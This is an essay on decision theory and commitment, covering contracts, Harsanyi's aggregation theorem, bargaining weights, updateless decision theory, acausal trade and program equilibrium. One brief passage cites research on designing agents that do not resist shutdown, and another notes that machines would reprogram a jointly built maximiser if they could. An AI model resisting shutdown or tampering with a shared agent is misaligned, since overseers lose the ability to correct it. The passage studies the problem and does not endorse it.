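Suppose the paperclip machine's factory can turn its wire into 1,000 paperclips or 1,500 thumbtacks, while a thumbtack machine's factory can make 1,500 paperclips or 1,000 thumbtacks. Each machine gets 1,000 of the item it wants by making it directly, but 1,500 if each makes what the other wants and they trade. The paperclip machine would then make only thumbtacks. Its preference for making them is derived from wanting paperclips and believing that the other machine will trade paperclips for thumbtacks, though an observer might conclude that it values thumbtacks for their own sake.

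If the thumbtack machine has to deliver first, the paperclip machine faces the same temptation as the agent in the promise game. It could keep the 1,500 paperclips it has received and use its own wire to make another 1,000. The thumbtack machine can predict this, so it won't deliver unless something prevents the paperclip machine from doing so.

### A fine instead of a new preference

Suppose that before Alice moves, she and the agent sign a contract. If she plays Nice and the agent doesn't reward her, a court will impose a fine that lowers the agent's utility by f. If f is more than 1, the agent will give the reward, as it does with the visible penalty, so Alice plays Nice.

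A fine of 1.5 leads to the same play and the same payoffs as a penalty of 1.5, but the payoffs have different meanings. The contract replaces the outcome "Nice, no reward, no fine" with "Nice, no reward, fine". The agent can no longer get the first outcome but still values it at 3. An agent that adds the penalty to its utility function can still get that outcome, but now values it at 1.5.

How well a contract works depends on how reliably it is enforced. If the court collects the fine f with probability e, the agent expects to lose e · f by withholding the reward. A fine of 1.5 therefore works only if e is above 2/3, while a fine of 10 works if e is above 1/10.

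### Releasing the agent

Suppose that after Alice has played Nice, the court offers to cancel the fine, with no other consequences. An agent that has only signed the contract will accept, because it can then withhold the reward and get 3 instead of 2. It would even give up something worth almost 1 to have the fine cancelled. An agent that has changed its preferences gains nothing from permission to withhold the reward, because it values giving the reward at 2 and withholding it at 1.5. It would give up to 0.5 to prevent its old utility function from being restored.

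This criterion separates contracts from changes of preference because releasing the agent restores the outcome that the contract removed. The agent then has to rank the reward against "no reward, no fine", the two outcomes whose order a change of utility function would reverse. The criterion is of little use to Alice, since she has to decide before anyone can apply it.

An agent may also refuse release because it doesn't believe the offer. Suppose it thinks the offer is genuine with probability q and that otherwise the fine of 1.5 still applies. Withholding the reward is then worth 3q + 1.5(1 − q), which is more than 2 only if q is above 1/3. A suspicious agent might therefore act as if its preferences had changed, even though its utility function is the same.

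Someone who has always hated breaking her word might also refuse the court's offer, even though her preferences haven't changed. She would accept if Alice herself released her from the promise, because she wouldn't be breaking it. The agent in the promise game has no such aversion, because its utility of 3 for withholding the reward already includes everything it cares about, so if it refuses an offer it believes, its preferences have changed.

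An agent may accept release from a commitment whether or not its preferences have changed. Parfit's Russian asks his wife to release him because he has lost his ideals, whereas the agent in the promise game wants release because it has always preferred to keep the reward. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each agent wanted when it made the commitment.

Contracts also have the practical advantage that the other party can waive a fine. If the agent needed the reward for an emergency, it could ask Alice to waive even a fine of 100, and she might agree. An agent that had added a penalty of 100 to its utility function wouldn't want to ask for a waiver.

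### Harsanyi's theorem

A contract that lists every action becomes unwieldy when the parties will face many decisions together. They can instead agree to maximise a compromise utility function, which is a weighted combination of their utility functions. The term appears in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that agents get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same weighted sum, and he applies this even to agents that can't communicate.

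The main argument for adding utilities, rather than combining them in some other way, comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that every member of a group is VNM-rational, that the group's own preferences also satisfy the axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It follows that the group maximises

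w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

plus a constant, where the u's are the members' utility functions and the w's are fixed weights. These assumptions allow a weight to be zero or negative. To make every weight positive, the group must also prefer one lottery to another if some member does and everyone else likes it at least as much. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers have proved the theorem in several other ways.

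Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum from an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility to 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. For the group, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

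- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

With either coin toss, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be too. Since two coconuts are worth 0, the group's utility for "apple and strawberry" must equal its utility for "apple and coconut" plus its utility for "coconut and strawberry".

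Ann is also indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and otherwise a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the group is indifferent too, so it values "apple and coconut" at a · w, where w is the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. By the same reasoning, the group values "coconut and strawberry" at s · v, where v is its utility for giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana. The group therefore values "apple and strawberry" at a · w + s · v.

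Someone who cares about equality might object to the comparison of the coin tosses. The first toss either gives both people something they like or gives both a coconut, while the second always favours one of them, so a group might prefer the first. Harsanyi's assumption rules out this preference if neither Ann nor Bob shares it. The assumption is controversial as a principle for a society, but it seems reasonable for a contract, whose only purpose is to give the parties what they want.

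### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so parties that haven't yet agreed on them have to bargain. Suppose the two machines agree to run both factories to maximise w times the number of paperclips plus (1 − w) times the number of thumbtacks.

| Weight on paperclips | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
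| Above 0.6 | 2,500 | 0 |

Each machine can get 1,000 without an agreement, so neither will accept a weight that leaves it with nothing. If another firm offers the paperclip machine 1,600 paperclips for its thumbtacks, the machine will no longer settle for 1,500. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* discusses two standard bargaining solutions that can set the weights. Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Here both give about 1,717 paperclips and 1,175 thumbtacks.

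The pseudonymous writer Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that if a result can't be improved for one party without making it worse for another, we can always interpret it as maximising some weighted sum and work out the weights. In the new bargain, the weight on paperclips is exactly 0.6. It has risen only because the paperclip machine has a better alternative. The weight also depends on the units. If the thumbtack machine's utility function counted boxes of 100 thumbtacks, the same agreement would give each box a weight of 40.

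Agreeing on the weights isn't always enough, because two plans can tie. At a weight of 0.6, making 2,500 paperclips and no thumbtacks scores 1,500, the same as the plan the machines bargained for, so an agent that maximised only the weighted sum might choose either. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists this among the problems that a theory of negotiation still has to solve. He adds that parties may try to get a higher weight by exaggerating how well they could do without an agreement.

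### Trading away a utility function

Instead of signing a contract, each machine could rewrite itself to maximise the sum, say with equal weights. The paperclip machine judges this change by its old utility function, under which the agreement is worth 1,500 and no agreement is worth 1,000. Rewriting itself is therefore a trade in which the machine gives up its old utility function.

The release criterion confirms the change. Suppose the thumbtack machine has already delivered 1,500 paperclips, and someone frees the paperclip machine from all its obligations. If the paperclip machine had merely signed a contract, it would now make 1,000 more paperclips. But because it rewrote itself, it values those paperclips at 500 and the 1,500 thumbtacks it could make instead at 750, so it makes the thumbtacks, even if a fire has just destroyed the thumbtack machine.

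The machines could also build a third machine that maximises the sum of their utility functions, and hand both factories over to it. No utility function changes, since the new machine never had a different one and the original two keep theirs. But either of the original machines would reprogram the new one if it could, so they have to make that impossible.

### Partners who expect different things

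Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. Partners often disagree about what will happen, and Critch worked out what an efficient joint policy looks like when they do. A policy is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, judged by each party's own beliefs and utility function.

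Critch proved that a policy for two parties is efficient if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that it always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁ · E₁ + w₂ · P₂ · E₂

Here P₁ is the probability that the first party's original beliefs assigned to everything observed so far, taking the agent's own actions as given. E₁ is the utility that the first party now expects from the action and what follows it. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second party. The party whose beliefs better predicted the observations therefore gains weight relative to the other. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, and the weights stay in the proportion that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

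Suppose Ann thinks each day has a 0.8 chance of rain, Bob thinks it has a 0.2 chance, and both think the weather on different days is independent. They start with equal weights. After one rainy day, the weights are 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, or 4 to 1. After a second, they are 0.32 and 0.02, or 16 to 1.

Critch uses an example to explain why Ann should get more of what she *wants* because she was right about the weather. Two people own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake looks to the robot, but one is 90% sure it will look red and the other is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27. An efficient policy therefore includes a bet. A robot with fixed weights can't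 carry out this bet, because the colour doesn't affect how much either person values the cake.

We can combine the two examples by having the robot divide a new cake between Ann and Bob every evening, after seeing that day's weather. If the utilities of the cakes add together, the robot gives the whole cake to one person whenever that person's weight is more than twice the other's.

| Weather so far | Ann's weight to Bob's | That evening's cake |
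|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4 to 1 | All to Ann |
| Rain, rain | 16 to 1 | All to Ann |
| Rain, rain, dry | 4 to 1 | All to Ann |
| Rain, rain, dry, dry | 1 to 1 | Half each |
| Rain, rain, dry, dry, dry | 1 to 4 | All to Bob |

Like the person who orders Tuesday's coffee on Monday, the robot keeps the same ranking of fully described outcomes throughout, and those outcomes include the weather. If we asked it on the first morning how it would divide the cake after any of these sequences, it would give the answers in the table. Someone who saw only the cakes would think it had gradually switched its loyalty from Ann to Bob.

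Critch shows this formally by imagining that a coin toss at the start decides whether the world works as Ann believes and only her utility counts, or as Bob believes and only his counts. An efficient robot acts as if it had one fixed utility function for this imaginary situation, and every rainy day makes it more confident that the coin landed in Ann's favour. Critch calls the coin a fiction but suggests that something similar may happen in people. If a person unknowingly acted on a compromise between several outlooks and one of them gained weight, she might feel that she was discovering the answer to a moral question.

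Bob's utility function hasn't changed either, and after two rainy days he would gladly accept release from the agreement. Critch and Russell (2017) warn in *Servant of Many Masters* that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

The bet may also be a bad idea. If the true chance of a red cake is 1/2, each person gets 15 on average from the bet but could have had 20 by sharing. Whatever the true chance is, at least one of them does worse on average by betting. They agree only because each thinks the other is mistaken, which economists call spurious unanimity. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), if a group must follow unanimous preferences and may not rank one option at least as high as another unless some member does, it can respect everyone's preferences only if all members share a single set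 of probabilities.

Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own, an assumption he calls critical. If Ann suspected that Bob had seen a weather report, she would want to hear about it before betting against him. If they then agreed on a probability of 0.5, the weights would stay equal whatever the weather.

Weights can also shift when the parties agree about everything except how much to discount the future. Suppose one party multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each day of delay and the other by 0.5. If their joint agent starts with equal weights, the patient party's weight in its plans for day 10 is (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, times the other's. When day 10 arrives, the agent has to keep that ratio, because if it went back to equal weights it would abandon its own plan, as the hyperbolic agent does. Its rewards therefore have to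 depend on more than its present situation, and *Consistent Aggregation* calls such rewards "non-Markovian" in its title.

### Contracts between parts of an agent

A system made of several subagents, each with its own utility function, may have no utility function as a whole. The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such subagents will make contracts with each other until the system has a utility function. In their example, Wentworth and Lorell share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one.

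| Topping | Utility to Wentworth | Utility to Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. They can't be indifferent between anchovy and each of the others, because transitivity would then make them indifferent between mushroom and pepperoni too. The pair therefore violates completeness, so it wasn't VNM-rational at the start, even if both men were.

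Suppose Wentworth and Lorell are equally likely to begin with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and Wentworth will veto the trade. If they have anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni, and Lorell will veto it. They therefore keep what they started with, and this even chance of mushroom or anchovy is worth 1.5 to Wentworth and 2 to Lorell. If they sign a contract beforehand giving up their vetoes, they have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth 2 to Wentworth and 2.5 to Lorell. The contract in effect replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer.

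If they were much more likely to start with anchovy, Lorell could lose by giving up his veto. In that case, Wentworth and Lorell propose using a lottery to decide whether he keeps it, with odds that leave the chance of ending up with anchovy unchanged. They present the argument as informal, and it assumes that both men expect the same offers.

The contract in which both give up their vetoes ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. A compromise utility function gives the same ranking if Wentworth's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. But the ranking doesn't settle whether the pair would exchange anchovy for an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom, which they should do only if his weight is above 1/2. To become VNM-rational, the pair would have to settle every such choice between lotteries. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon,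 extends Harsanyi's theorem to groups that haven't settled every choice, and represents their preferences by a set of weighted sums instead of one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the pair's loss comes from its veto rule. An agent with the same incomplete preferences can instead look ahead. If it has mushroom and knows that accepting anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, it should accept, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. It also needs a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. For example, if it has given up pepperoni for anchovy, it must refuse mushroom. Thornley argues that such an agent avoids the loss without acting against its preferences, since it uses the rule only to choose between options that it doesn't rank.

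Wentworth objects that agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that an agent can take into account how likely later offers are, and that an agent that doesn't foresee an offer won't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He accepts that a far-sighted designer might want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but regards this as a different claim.

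Thornley's reply is more convincing for a single agent than for two people with vetoes. If the pair follows his rule and ends up with anchovy instead of mushroom, it has lost nothing by its joint ranking, but Wentworth's utility has fallen from 2 to 1, so he may still want a contract that protects him. Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design artificial agents that don't resist being shut down. He concedes that such an agent may be indifferent to completing its preferences, because the choices it would make afterwards needn't be any worse by its present preferences.

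Wentworth and Lorell's contract helps give the pair a utility function it didn't have before, so it isn't an example of a VNM-rational agent replacing one utility function with another. Each man's own utility function also stays the same. If someone tore up the contract while the pair held a mushroom pizza, Wentworth would go back to vetoing anchovy.

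## Acting on what others predict

The agent in the promise game can get Alice to play Nice by visibly changing its utility function, or by signing a contract with a large enough fine. If Alice is good at predicting what the agent will do, it may only need to adopt a policy of rewarding her, because she would then expect the reward and play Nice.

### How accurate Alice has to be

Suppose Alice plays Nice if she predicts a reward and Mean if she doesn't. Suppose also that she is right with probability p whichever policy the agent has. If the agent's policy is to reward her, she plays Nice with probability p, so the agent expects 2p. If its policy is to withhold, she plays Nice only when she is wrong, so it expects 3(1 − p). Rewarding is the better policy when 2p > 3(1 − p), which is when p > 0.6.

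| Alice's accuracy | Policy of rewarding | Policy of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 |

Alice's predictions also have to be reliable enough to act on. Suppose her accuracy is 0.8, but only 10 in every 100 agents she meets would reward her. She predicts a reward from 8 of those 10, and also from 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 agents she expects to reward her would do so, or about 31%. She needs more than 50%, so she should play Mean whatever she predicts. Among such agents, her accuracy would have to be above 0.9 for a policy of rewarding to benefit anyone.

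The best-known puzzle about prediction is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains a million dollars if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done, but people who take one box usually leave much richer. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) points out that Nozick required only highly accurate predictions, not perfect ones. If you care only about expected money, the policy of taking one box is better whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

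*The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* (Geanakoplos, 1996) compares the puzzle to the familiar game theory result that an additional attractive option can make a player worse off. Being able to take both boxes hurts you because it changes what the predictor expects. Being able to withhold the reward hurts the agent in the same way, since an agent that had to reward Alice would get 2 instead of 0. But the agent has already seen Alice play Nice when it chooses, whereas someone facing Newcomb's problem doesn't know what is in the opaque box. This makes giving the reward harder to justify.

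### Whether the last act is rational

Once Alice has played Nice, the agent's unchanged utility function still favours withholding the reward, and nothing it does now can affect her prediction.

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can still be rational to give the reward. He distinguished straightforward maximisers, who always choose the action that is best for them, from constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they recognise as having the same disposition, provided they expect to benefit from the arrangement. If people can tell the two types apart, they will cooperate only with constrained maximisers. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) explains that a constrained maximiser benefits from the opportunities her disposition brings, not from the choices it leads her to make. Gauthier concluded, as he did about nuclear retaliation,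 that because it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on it.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, objects that the argument for acquiring the disposition later becomes an argument for dropping it. Before Alice moves, the agent does better by being disposed to reward her. After she moves, the disposition can no longer influence her, so by the same standard the agent should drop it and withhold the reward. If the agent can't drop it, it has rationally turned itself into something that acts irrationally. MacIntosh adds that Gauthier defines rational choice as satisfying one's present considered preferences as fully as possible. On MacIntosh's alternative, the agent comes to prefer giving the reward, so giving it is rational by ordinary standards.

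In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the main defence of the resolute agent, Edward McClennen argued instead that a resolute agent does better than a sophisticated one, which pays outsiders to restrict its later choices. He made a similar complaint about groups in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), arguing that people who follow the standard theory have to settle for second best because it treats a rule as no more than a useful guide.

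The main objection is that resolute choice isn't possible. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of McClennen's book, reports the critics' view that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out, because at each point they will choose as if they were starting afresh. If so, a sophisticated agent can't be blamed for not following a plan that nobody could follow. According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self has an incentive to respect the earlier self's resolution where resolute choice leads to the best outcome for the two selves together. But in the promise game, the later self already has the benefit of Alice's trust and would get more by breaking the resolution. It has an incentive to keep the resolution only if it judges the plan as a whole, and the critics deny that it should.

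McClennen also claims that his agent never acts against the preferences it has when it chooses. The agent ranks an action partly by the plan it belongs to, so it can prefer giving the reward even though it would prefer withholding it if it considered the results apart from the plan. He suggests that such context-dependent preferences can be rational because they are useful.

This brings his view close to MacIntosh's. If the agent cares whether it follows its plan, then "no reward, plan abandoned" is an outcome with a utility below 2, and the agent is playing a different game. If it doesn't care, then it still prefers the result of withholding, and MacIntosh asks why it should stick to its plan.

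The VNM axioms don't settle this dispute, because they don't determine whether the agent should apply its utility function to policies or to single acts. If p is above 0.6, the agent prefers the lottery from a policy of rewarding to the lottery from a policy of withholding. It also prefers 3 for certain to 2 for certain. These rankings are consistent and come from the same utility function, but the first favours rewarding and the second favours withholding. Someone who holds the behaviouristic view might say that an agent that freely gives the reward shows that it prefers to. On that view, the agent doesn't act against its preferences, but its preferences must differ from those in the original game.

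### Choosing a policy and sticking to it

Updateless decision theory recommends applying the utility function to policies, which are rules for turning observations into actions. Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In McAllister's formulation, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), the agent uses its initial beliefs to calculate the expected utility of every possible policy. It picks the best one and does whatever that policy prescribes for what it observes. The theory is "updateless" because the agent doesn't first revise its probabilities in light of the observation. In the promise game with an accuracy above 0.6, the agent adopts the policy of rewarding Alice and doesn't reconsider when it sees that she has played Nice.

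LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an updateless agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. Game theorists usually reject plans that rely on threats an agent would later prefer not to carry out. But an updateless leader in MacIntosh's deterrence dilemma would retaliate if a policy of retaliating made an attack unlikely enough, even though the leader never came to want to retaliate.

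The first version of the theory mistakenly evaluated each action separately. Suppose we toss a coin, show the agent the result, and offer it $10 or $20, but give it nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that evaluates its choice on heads separately may choose $10 because it expects it would have chosen $10 on tails, while an agent that compares whole policies always chooses $20.

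The theory's recommendation is harder to accept in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on heads. Judged before the toss, a policy of paying costs $50 on average and raises your expected winnings by 5,000 · (2p − 1) dollars, where p is the predictor's accuracy, so it is the better policy if p is above 50.5%. But if the coin has landed heads, you will never get the $10,000, whereas the agent that rewards Alice has at least received something in return.

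Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, thinks that an agent should become one that pays if it considers the problem in advance, but would gain nothing by doing so if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads. He describes a similar limit for agents that consider only what their decisions will cause. They would change themselves to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but only if the predictor makes its prediction after learning of the change. Such an agent would reward Alice if she predicted its behaviour after it changed, but not if she had made up her mind earlier.

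The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a case that many people regard as decisive against this kind of theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives a version in which you must open one of two boxes. Opening the right one will cover your home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left one contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor expected you to choose the right one, and is empty otherwise. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see a bomb in the left box. Functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, still recommends opening the left box and burning to death, because the left box is almost always empty for people whose policy is to open it.

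Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, called this recommendation "insane". In his post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he rejects the idea behind it, that a way of choosing is rational if agents who choose that way do well. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, but Schwarz thinks it is irrational to leave the $1,000 in the other box.

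*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* tries to resolve the disagreement by treating these choices as loyalty to one's past self rather than as rational acts. Its example is Parfit's hitchhiker, a version of the promise game in which a man is stranded in the desert without money. A driver will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once there, a hitchhiker who has committed himself to paying wishes he could keep the money, but pays.

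Calling this loyalty makes it easier to understand, but it may imply that the hitchhiker's utility function has changed after all. If he has come to care about loyalty to his past self for its own sake, he has acquired a new fundamental preference. If he doesn't care about it, we still need to explain what motivates him to pay.

### Who would accept release

Suppose that after Alice has played Nice, someone credibly offers to free the agent from whatever makes it reward her, including any disposition or resolution. The release criterion assumes that an agent acts on its present ranking of outcomes. An agent with a built-in mechanism would therefore accept the offer, because it would rather withhold the reward, while an agent whose preferences have changed would refuse. The criterion gives the right result in both cases.

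But an agent could also refuse without changing its utility function. A constrained maximiser would refuse if Gauthier is right that an honest person considers it irrational to take advantage of such opportunities, and a resolute agent would refuse because accepting means abandoning its plan.

An updateless agent's answer depends on how often such offers come up. Suppose one follows Nice with probability e, and Alice can predict perfectly how the agent will respond. If the agent's policy is to accept release and otherwise reward her, she expects

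(1 − e) · 1 + e · (−1) = 1 − 2e

and plays Nice as long as e is below 1/2. The agent then gets 2 + e, which is better than the 2 it would get by refusing. If e is above 1/2, Alice would play Mean, so the agent should refuse.

We can tell these agents apart from one with new preferences by removing the prediction. Suppose a coin decides whether Alice plays Nice or Mean. An agent that has added a visible penalty of 1.5 still rewards her after Nice, because it prefers to. An updateless agent with the original utility function doesn't, because its policy can't influence the coin.

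| Agent | Accepts release | Rewards Alice if a coin chose Nice |
|---|---|---|
| Has a mechanism that forces it to reward | Yes | Only if the mechanism covers this case |
| Constrained maximiser | No | Probably not |
| Resolute | No | No, since it had no reason to resolve to |
| Updateless | Only if such offers are rare enough | No |
| Has changed its utility function | No | Yes |

### Trade between agents that never meet

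Some writers think two agents can cooperate even if, unlike Alice and the agent, they can't communicate or affect each other in any way. LessWrong calls this acausal trade, in which each agent benefits by predicting what the other wants and doing it.

The simplest cases involve agents who think alike. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe with two halves, with an exact double of himself in the other half. If he wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone at one here, since his double will do the same. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it was as good as causing for getting things done.

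The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a game for twenty players who can't communicate. A player who asks for the billion-dollar prize wins it only if nobody else asks. If they all reason the same way, the best each can do is ask with probability 1/20. There is then a 38% chance that exactly one of them asks, so each has about a 1.9% chance of winning.

Acausal trade extends this to agents with different aims. In the basic model of *Acausal trade*, Armstrong puts each agent in a separate room, where it can act only on what is in the room and can't be sure that the others exist. In a later post, he gives an example of an ideal trade, in which one agent likes staples, another likes green things, and both decide to make green staples.

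Suppose the first machine can make 1,000 staples, or 900 if it also has to paint them green. The second can make 1,000 green objects, or 900 if they have to be staples. If each ignores the other, the first gets 1,000 staples and the second gets 1,000 green objects. If both make green staples, there are 1,800 green staples, which both machines prefer. This works only if the first machine values staples in a room it will never see, much as people care about distant strangers and the long dead.

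The first machine paints its staples only because it expects the second to respond to its policy. Suppose the second makes staples if it predicts that the first will paint, and its prediction is right with probability p. Painting is worth 900 + 900p to the first machine, and not painting is worth 1,000 + 900(1 − p), so it should paint if p is above 5/9, or about 0.56. If the first machine isn't sure that the second exists, the second's predictions must be more accurate for painting to be worthwhile. With an accuracy of 0.8, the first machine should paint only if the chance that the second exists is above about 19%.

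The first machine's preference for green paint is only derived, as in ordinary trade. If it learnt that the other room was empty, it would stop painting.

One objection is that each machine could cheat at the last moment. The reply on LessWrong is that a good enough predictor would foresee this too. In one respect, cheating is harder to justify here than in the promise game. Neither machine finds out what the other has done, so neither can reason that it has already received the benefit. But someone who thinks you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem will think each machine should cheat, because its decision can't affect what happens in the other room.

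### Circles, unequal partners and rival deals

Each machine is supposed to predict what the other will do, which depends on what the other predicts about it. If each tried to do this by simulating the other in full, neither would finish. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, analyses the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem as cases of cyclic reasoning, and argues for a principle that restricts how people may use predictions of their own choices when deciding. MacIntosh noticed the same danger in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players may wait forever if each cooperates only if the other does. He avoids this by having each cooperate if the other *prefers* to cooperate with cooperators, since that preference doesn't depend on what the other decides.

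A circle can also have more than one solution. If each machine expects the other to make green staples in return, both do so, and if each expects the other to ignore it, they ignore each other. Their expectations are correct in both cases. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* uses the term "self-confirming linkings" for beliefs about how agents' decisions are connected that become true when the agents believe them. Such linkings help agents who can make open promises to each other, but two agents without any contact also need some reason to expect the same linking.

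The machines also have to be good enough at predicting each other. If the second machine can predict the first perfectly but the first can only guess about the second, the first machine's behaviour can't depend on the second's policy, so the second has no reason to make staples and the first has no reason to paint. Each machine must also have something to offer the other. According to LessWrong, a much weaker agent may be unable to do anything worthwhile for a stronger one.

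Even agents that predict each other well may expect different deals. In his basic model, Armstrong treats a trade as fair if both agents gain equally by their own utility functions, which assumes a common scale. Another post in *Acausal trade* considers alternatives, such as weighting each function by the probability that an agent with it exists, or having an agent trade only if it gains compared with no trade. These rules give each side different amounts of help. The paperclip and thumbtack machines could haggle over this, but agents who can't communicate have to guess which rule the other will use, and if they guess wrong they may not trade at all. Armstrong suggests that agents with the broadest ideas of fairness will find the most partners, though they will probably gain less from each.

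Green staples are an unusually easy case because colouring a staple hardly interferes with making it. An agent that wants more green things and one that wants fewer can offer each other little except holding back. Armstrong also points out that an agent willing to trade may still find no partner if the agents it could trade with think agents like it are too rare to be worth trading with.

### Programs that read each other's code

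Prediction can be exact if each player is represented by a computer program and the programs can read each other. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) traces the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) developed it from John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read.

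Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and can get no more than the payoff from mutual defection, so neither has a reason to switch. The programs avoid circular reasoning because they compare texts and never run each other.

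The same method works in the promise game. Alice and the agent can both submit the same program, which checks whether the two submitted texts match. If they do, it plays Nice in Alice's role and gives the reward in the agent's role. Otherwise, it plays Mean or withholds the reward. If the agent submits a different program, Alice's plays Mean and the agent gets 0 instead of 2. If Alice submits a different one, she gets 0 or −1 instead of 1. Neither player's utility function changes. The agent would still rather withhold the reward after Alice's program plays Nice, but it can't replace its own program by then, so the program serves as a commitment.

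Players who predict each other perfectly still have to choose which deal to make. Tennenholtz proved that programs can achieve any payoffs that some combination of strategies would produce, as long as each player gets at least what the others can't prevent them from getting. In the promise game, the programs could agree that the agent will reward Alice with probability r. The agent then gets 3 − r and Alice gets 2r − 1. A guaranteed reward gives them 2 and 1, while a 60% chance of one gives them 2.4 and 0.2. The agent prefers r to be barely above 1/2, and Alice prefers it to be 1. If each submits a program that insists on a different r, the texts don't match and both get 0.

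In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) stresses that Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so one accidental extra comma could turn cooperation into defection. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that depend on exact copies very brittle and instead study programs that run each other. These programs respond in the same way to opponents that act alike, even if the opponents' code differs.

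Two programs that run each other will again loop forever unless something stops them. For example, a program could cooperate with a probability of 1% without running the other program, and otherwise run it and copy what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, and both cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this one cooperates only 1% of the time.

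### Caring about what others expect

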